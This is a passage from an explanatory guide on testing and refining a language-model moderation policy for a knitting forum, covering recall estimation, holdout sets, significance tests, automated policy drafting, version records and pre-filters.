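| Flagged | 900 | 200 | 120 | 540 |
| Not flagged | 29,100 | 300 | 3 | 291 |

The classifier flagged 120 of the 123 violations in the sample, which looks like 98% recall. But each unflagged post in the sample stands for 97 others, so the estimate has to use the last column:

recall = 540 / (540 + 291) ≈ 65%

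Even this figure is uncertain, because it depends on only three posts. The true rate of violations among unflagged posts could be from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts recall between 39% and 90%. The moderators can narrow the range by taking extra samples from unflagged posts that are more likely to break a rule, such as those that members reported or that a broader version of the policy flags. They have to record which group each post came from, or they can't weight the results.

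The mix of posts also changes F1. With the full written policy, Gemma 4's F1 on ModerationBench was 52 on random posts, 81 on posts resembling moderated ones and 92 on moderated posts, according to figures that Mazzoni and Failla reproduce. Most of that difference comes from the share of posts in each group that violate the policy. If the model had the same recall and false alarm rate in every group as it had on random posts, its F1 would still be about 78 on the posts resembling moderated ones and 80 on the moderated posts.

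A golden set made up mostly of obvious violations can also fail to show an improvement. Majumdar and colleagues found that detailed rules raised F1 most on random posts, less on near-moderated posts and hardly at all on moderated posts, where scores were already high. A team that tested only on past removals might have concluded that the detailed rules didn't help.

A new rule may have no known violations yet. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) uses a model to turn real, allowed content into text summaries of violating variants, which serve as training data. The forum could create variants of its own posts in the same way to check that a new rule works at all. It should report results on these variants separately from results on real posts, because invented violations may be easier to recognise than real ones.

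### Why some posts must stay unused

Each time moderators edit the prompt after reading the classifier's errors on a set of posts, they fit the prompt a little more closely to those posts. The score on those posts can then rise without any improvement on new ones, which is called overfitting.

Luck alone can produce a noticeable gain. Suppose the moderators try ten equally good wordings, and that for any two of them, 26 of the 200 test posts are classified correctly under only one. On average, the highest-scoring wording will score nearly 3 percentage points above its true accuracy. *The Safety Operator* (2026) found a similar effect when it used automatic search to look for instructions that made a chatbot less likely to comply with harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. Of the 65 candidates that beat the original instruction during the search, only 31 did so again on new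 test data.

PolicyGuard divided its 2,000 messages into four sets to avoid this problem:

| Set | Messages | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 421 | writing the policy |
| Validation | 435 | reading errors and editing |
| Hidden holdout | 217 | testing the frozen policy |
| Frozen test | 927 | one final comparison |

A program had generated many of the messages from templates, so the team kept all messages from one template in the same set. The forum should also keep near-identical advertisements in the same set, or it will be testing the prompt on posts that are almost the same as those it used to write the prompt.

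The frozen policy got all 217 holdout messages right but only 96.8% of the final test set. If its real accuracy were 96.8% and its errors were independent, it would get a perfect holdout score less than once in 1,000 attempts. The holdout was probably easier, so the lower figure is a better guide to the policy's accuracy than the perfect score, which the team calls strong evidence against overfitting. Both sets are synthetic, so neither shows how the policy would perform on real messages.

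The forum can manage with two sets of posts, one for editing the prompt and one that the moderators don't look at until they have a version they want to adopt. If they read the errors in the second set and then edit the prompt again, they need new posts for the next final test.

### Comparing two versions on 200 posts

Suppose the moderators compare their current prompt with a revision on 200 unused posts. The current prompt gets 170 right (85%). The revision fixes 16 errors but makes 10 new ones, so it gets 176 right (88%).

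The other 174 posts give no information about which version is better, because both versions were right or both were wrong. McNemar's test uses only the 26 posts where one version was right and the other wrong. If the versions were equally good, each of these posts would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss:

χ² = (fixed − created)² / (fixed + created) = (16 − 10)² / 26 ≈ 1.38

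This gives a p-value of about 0.24, which means that if the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly one comparison in four. An exact calculation, which is safer with so few posts, gives 0.33. The 95% range for the change in accuracy is from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 8.

The same 3-point gain can be much stronger evidence if the revision creates fewer errors or the test is larger. These are the exact p-values:

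| Posts | Errors fixed | Errors created | Gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 10 | 3 points | 0.33 |
| 200 | 6 | 0 | 3 points | 0.03 |
| 200 | 20 | 6 | 7 points | 0.009 |
| 1,200 | 96 | 60 | 3 points | 0.005 |

The forum would need about 1,130 posts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points with this much disagreement. A model that gives different answers to identical prompts adds disagreements unrelated to the edit, so the moderators should also compare majority labels from three runs of each version.

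A revision may still be worth adopting despite a p-value of 0.24. If it corrects a plain mistake, such as a definition that left out members who ask whether anyone sells an item, the moderators have a reason to adopt it regardless of the average score. They then need the test only to check that the edit does no serious harm elsewhere. If they are choosing the new wording only because it scored better, 16 against 10 is too weak a result to justify the change.

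They should also read the 10 new errors. Leaving up ten advertisements may be acceptable in exchange for 16 fewer wrongly hidden posts, but missing ten attempts to steal passwords would not be. If the new errors all involve the same clause, another edit may fix them.

It helps to set the conditions for adopting a policy before seeing any results. The PolicyGuard team set two in advance: evidence that the policy caught more than 90% of sensitive messages, and a 95% range for the false alarm rate with an upper end below 5%. The upper end was 4.8%.

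OpenAI's user guide suggests simulating how a revised policy will label content before rolling it out. The forum can run the new prompt on a week of live posts without acting on its labels, then read the posts that the new and current prompts label differently. The guide also mentions comparing alternative definitions in production. That would mean applying different rules to different members during the trial, so testing the prompt without acting on its labels is fairer.

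### Letting a model write the policy

Language models can also draft or revise the policy. Most published gains are modest, and they depend on what the new text replaces.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that drafts a policy from a one-sentence definition of a category. The program searches the web for edge cases and common standards, extracts rules, merges duplicates and sorts what remains into sections. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, the resulting policies raised average F1 from 0.752 to 0.792 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.810 to 0.831 for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with the definition alone. Qwen's score on hate speech fell slightly.

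A test on an advertising company's own data allows a comparison with experts. The team replaced one section of the company's policy at a time and measured F1 on advertisements of that kind:

| Kind of advertisement | One-sentence section | Automatic section | Expert section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentative | 0.701 | 0.727 | 0.740 |
| Finance claims | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.833 |
| Exploitative | 0.839 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
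| Offensive | 0.679 | 0.786 | 0.893 |

The automatic draft did badly on finance claims, which Wu and colleagues attribute to compliance language and disclaimers specific to the company. The knitting forum would have the same problem with requested promotions, since no website explains when its members may name their shops. An automatic draft helps moderators find cases they haven't thought of, but they still have to decide them.

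Other systems use the errors made under a policy to revise it. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), a model rewrote guidelines for marking diseases in medical texts. One revision reduced the most common error, failing to mark mentions of a class of diseases, from seven cases to one, but introduced a false positive.

*VEPA* (2026) tries to limit such damage by giving the model that repairs the rules one list of examples to fix and another of examples whose labels must not change, and asking it to make as few changes as possible. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) also counts a correct "fail" label as an error if the model's reason differs from the human's. This should help reveal when a prompt gets the right label by accident, although the model's stated reason isn't always its real one.

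User reports also reveal errors to learn from. *LiSA* (2026) updates a guardrail's rules from occasional reports, some of them wrong, and reuses a broad rule only when enough evidence supports it. The forum should be equally careful. For example, three complaints from one angry seller are not enough reason to rewrite R1.

Gains are hard to attribute when several things change at once. In *SafeVision* (2025), a model updates the policy when an image classifier makes mistakes on content outside its categories, but each round also filters the training data and retrains the classifier. Readers therefore can't tell from the final score how much the policy edits helped.

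*Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) reports that Microsoft Azure's content filter blocked most of the requests during an attempt to optimise a prompt automatically. A forum that optimises a policy on hate speech or self-harm this way may have to run the model on its own hardware.

### Version records and model updates

A moderator who handles an appeal in June needs to know which version of the prompt was in use when the post was hidden in March. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy" that records every change to a prompt and the reason for it. They note that documenting every edit, down to the commas, is a burden, but that small changes in wording can alter decisions. Software can remove most of that burden by saving each version automatically, so people only have to write down the reasons.

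PolicyGuard identifies its frozen policy by a hash, a short code computed from the policy's text. Changing even one character of the text changes the code. The forum can store this code with each decision, along with the model version, the settings and the version of the software that assembles the thread and profile.

A regression test checks that an edit hasn't brought back an old mistake. Each time the moderators fix an error, they can add the post, along with a few plainly allowed posts of the same kind, to a list that every later version of the prompt must classify correctly. The share of the list that a prompt gets right isn't an estimate of its accuracy, because the moderators chose the posts and edited the prompt until it passed. When the policy itself changes, they have to update the labels on the list.

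The forum should also rerun its tests when the model changes. PolicyGuard's team ran one unchanged policy on four models:

| Model | Sensitive messages caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

The range in the paper's summary, 86.4% to 96.5%, excludes Llama. Of the 368 sensitive messages, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 13 and Llama missed about 132. The team had tuned the policy on gpt-oss-safeguard, which gave that model an advantage. The figures also come from four different models, so they overstate how much a routine update is likely to change the results. A service that runs an open model on its own hardware can choose when to update it, but one that uses a hosted model should run a fixed test set regularly, because the provider may change the model without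 much notice.

### Keeping three texts consistent

The forum now has three versions of its policy: the public rules, the guide for moderators and the prompt. They don't need the same wording, but they should lead to the same decisions:

| Change | Public rules | Moderators' guide | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace advertisements may state a discount instead of a price | update | update | update |
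| A new boundary example about needles | no change | update | update |
| Definitions become a bulleted list | no change | no change | update |

Using the same rule IDs in all three texts makes it easier to find every passage that a change affects. The moderators can check whether the public rules and the prompt still match by having one group label 50 posts using the rules and another label the same posts using the prompt. If most of the first group think a free pattern on a shop's website is banned and most of the second think it is allowed, members are probably holding back posts that the forum would accept.

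### Does the model reshape the policy?

Palla and colleagues object that this process may gradually change what a service enforces. Language models handle structured rules well, so policy writers have a reason to write rules that a model can apply easily, even when those rules don't match what the service wanted. Complex social questions then become simple yes/no judgements. If many services use similar models, their policies may also grow more alike. Palla and colleagues compare this with American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when a standard code pushed local stations towards the same mainstream norms.

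Vague rules also fail when people apply them. One of OpenAI's reasons for using GPT-4 is that human moderators may interpret a policy differently or take longer to absorb a change. Röttger and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other far more often when given detailed guidelines, and large platforms wrote black-and-white rules for frontline moderators before language models could read them. A vague clause doesn't preserve nuance either, because the model falls back on its prior.

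This reply shows that precise rules have benefits, but not that the precise rule is the one the service wanted. The automatic rewrites by He and colleagues turned several duties into weaker bans, which gives the objection some support. Palla and colleagues don't measure how often human authors make similar changes.

The forum can test both claims on its own policy. Before a rewrite, the owners label 100 difficult posts according to what they want to happen, and those labels stay fixed. Careful readers then label the posts strictly according to the old text and the new text, and the model does the same. Suppose the forum replaces "no excessive promotion" with "no more than one promotion in 30 days", sends the model each member's recent posts, and gets these results:

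| Labels that match | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Careful readers and the owners | 96 | 84 |
| The model and careful readers | 80 | 97 |
| The model and the owners | 78 | 83 |

If the moderators relabelled the golden set to follow the new text, accuracy would rise from 80% to 97%. But the model matches the owners' wishes on only five more posts than before, and the text no longer matches those wishes on 12 posts. Palla's objection and the reply would both be right in this case, because the new rule is easier to apply but is also a different rule.

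The owners may still prefer the new rule because members can understand and check it, which is a legitimate reason if they choose it openly. Otherwise, they can keep the numerical limit for ordinary cases and send the kinds of post it handles badly to a moderator. Palla and colleagues also recommend keeping a library of difficult real cases, such as satire and regional cultural references, to show where a simple rule fails.

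### When to stop editing

The moderators should stop editing when the policy's wording no longer causes the remaining errors. If most of those errors are on posts that annotators disagree about, accuracy may be close to the limit set by that disagreement. If the policy is clear and the model keeps making the same mistakes on clear-cut posts, adding another paragraph to the policy is unlikely to help.

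OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. The user guide says "thousands" of examples. Neither document gives the scores behind the claim, so a service has to compare the two approaches on its own data.

For the knitting forum, just labeling 20,000 posts at 30 seconds each would take about 167 hours, and if 2% of them broke a rule, the set would contain only 400 violations. This work makes more sense for a large service with a stable rule, many past decisions and a high volume of posts. OpenAI recommends the policy-reading approach when a harm is new or changing, when the domain is too nuanced for smaller classifiers, when examples are scarce, or when good, explainable labels matter more than speed.

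A service can reduce the cost of labelling by training a small classifier on labels from a larger one that reads the policy, as OpenAI suggested for GPT-4 in 2023. The small classifier will learn the larger one's mistakes along with its correct labels, so people still have to check a sample. The service also can no longer change decisions by editing the policy.

### Cheap filters before the policy-reading classifier

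A service can also combine the two kinds of classifier. OpenAI, for example, uses one kind to filter content before it reaches Safety Reasoner. In some cases OpenAI also runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so users don't have to wait but the company can still step in if the content turns out to be unsafe.

Suppose the forum gets 1,000 posts a day, 20 of which break a rule. A filter passes on 150 posts, including 19 of the 20 violations, and the policy-reading classifier catches 90% of the violations it receives:

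overall recall = 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 86%

Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured an average of 22 seconds per post at medium reasoning effort. At that speed, classifying a day's posts one after another takes 55 minutes instead of about six hours, but the forum misses about one more violation a day.

The filter should therefore flag generously. To check it, the moderators can run it on known violations. If it flags all 150 violations in a representative sample, it probably misses fewer than 2%. Spot-checking discarded posts is much less efficient. If one of the 850 posts discarded each day is a violation, a moderator who reads 20 of them daily would find one about every six weeks.

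The moderators also have to retest the filter whenever the policy changes. If they add a rule against copying whole patterns from books, a filter trained to spot advertisements will discard most of the offending posts before the classifier sees them, so the classifier will rarely apply the new rule even though it is in the prompt.
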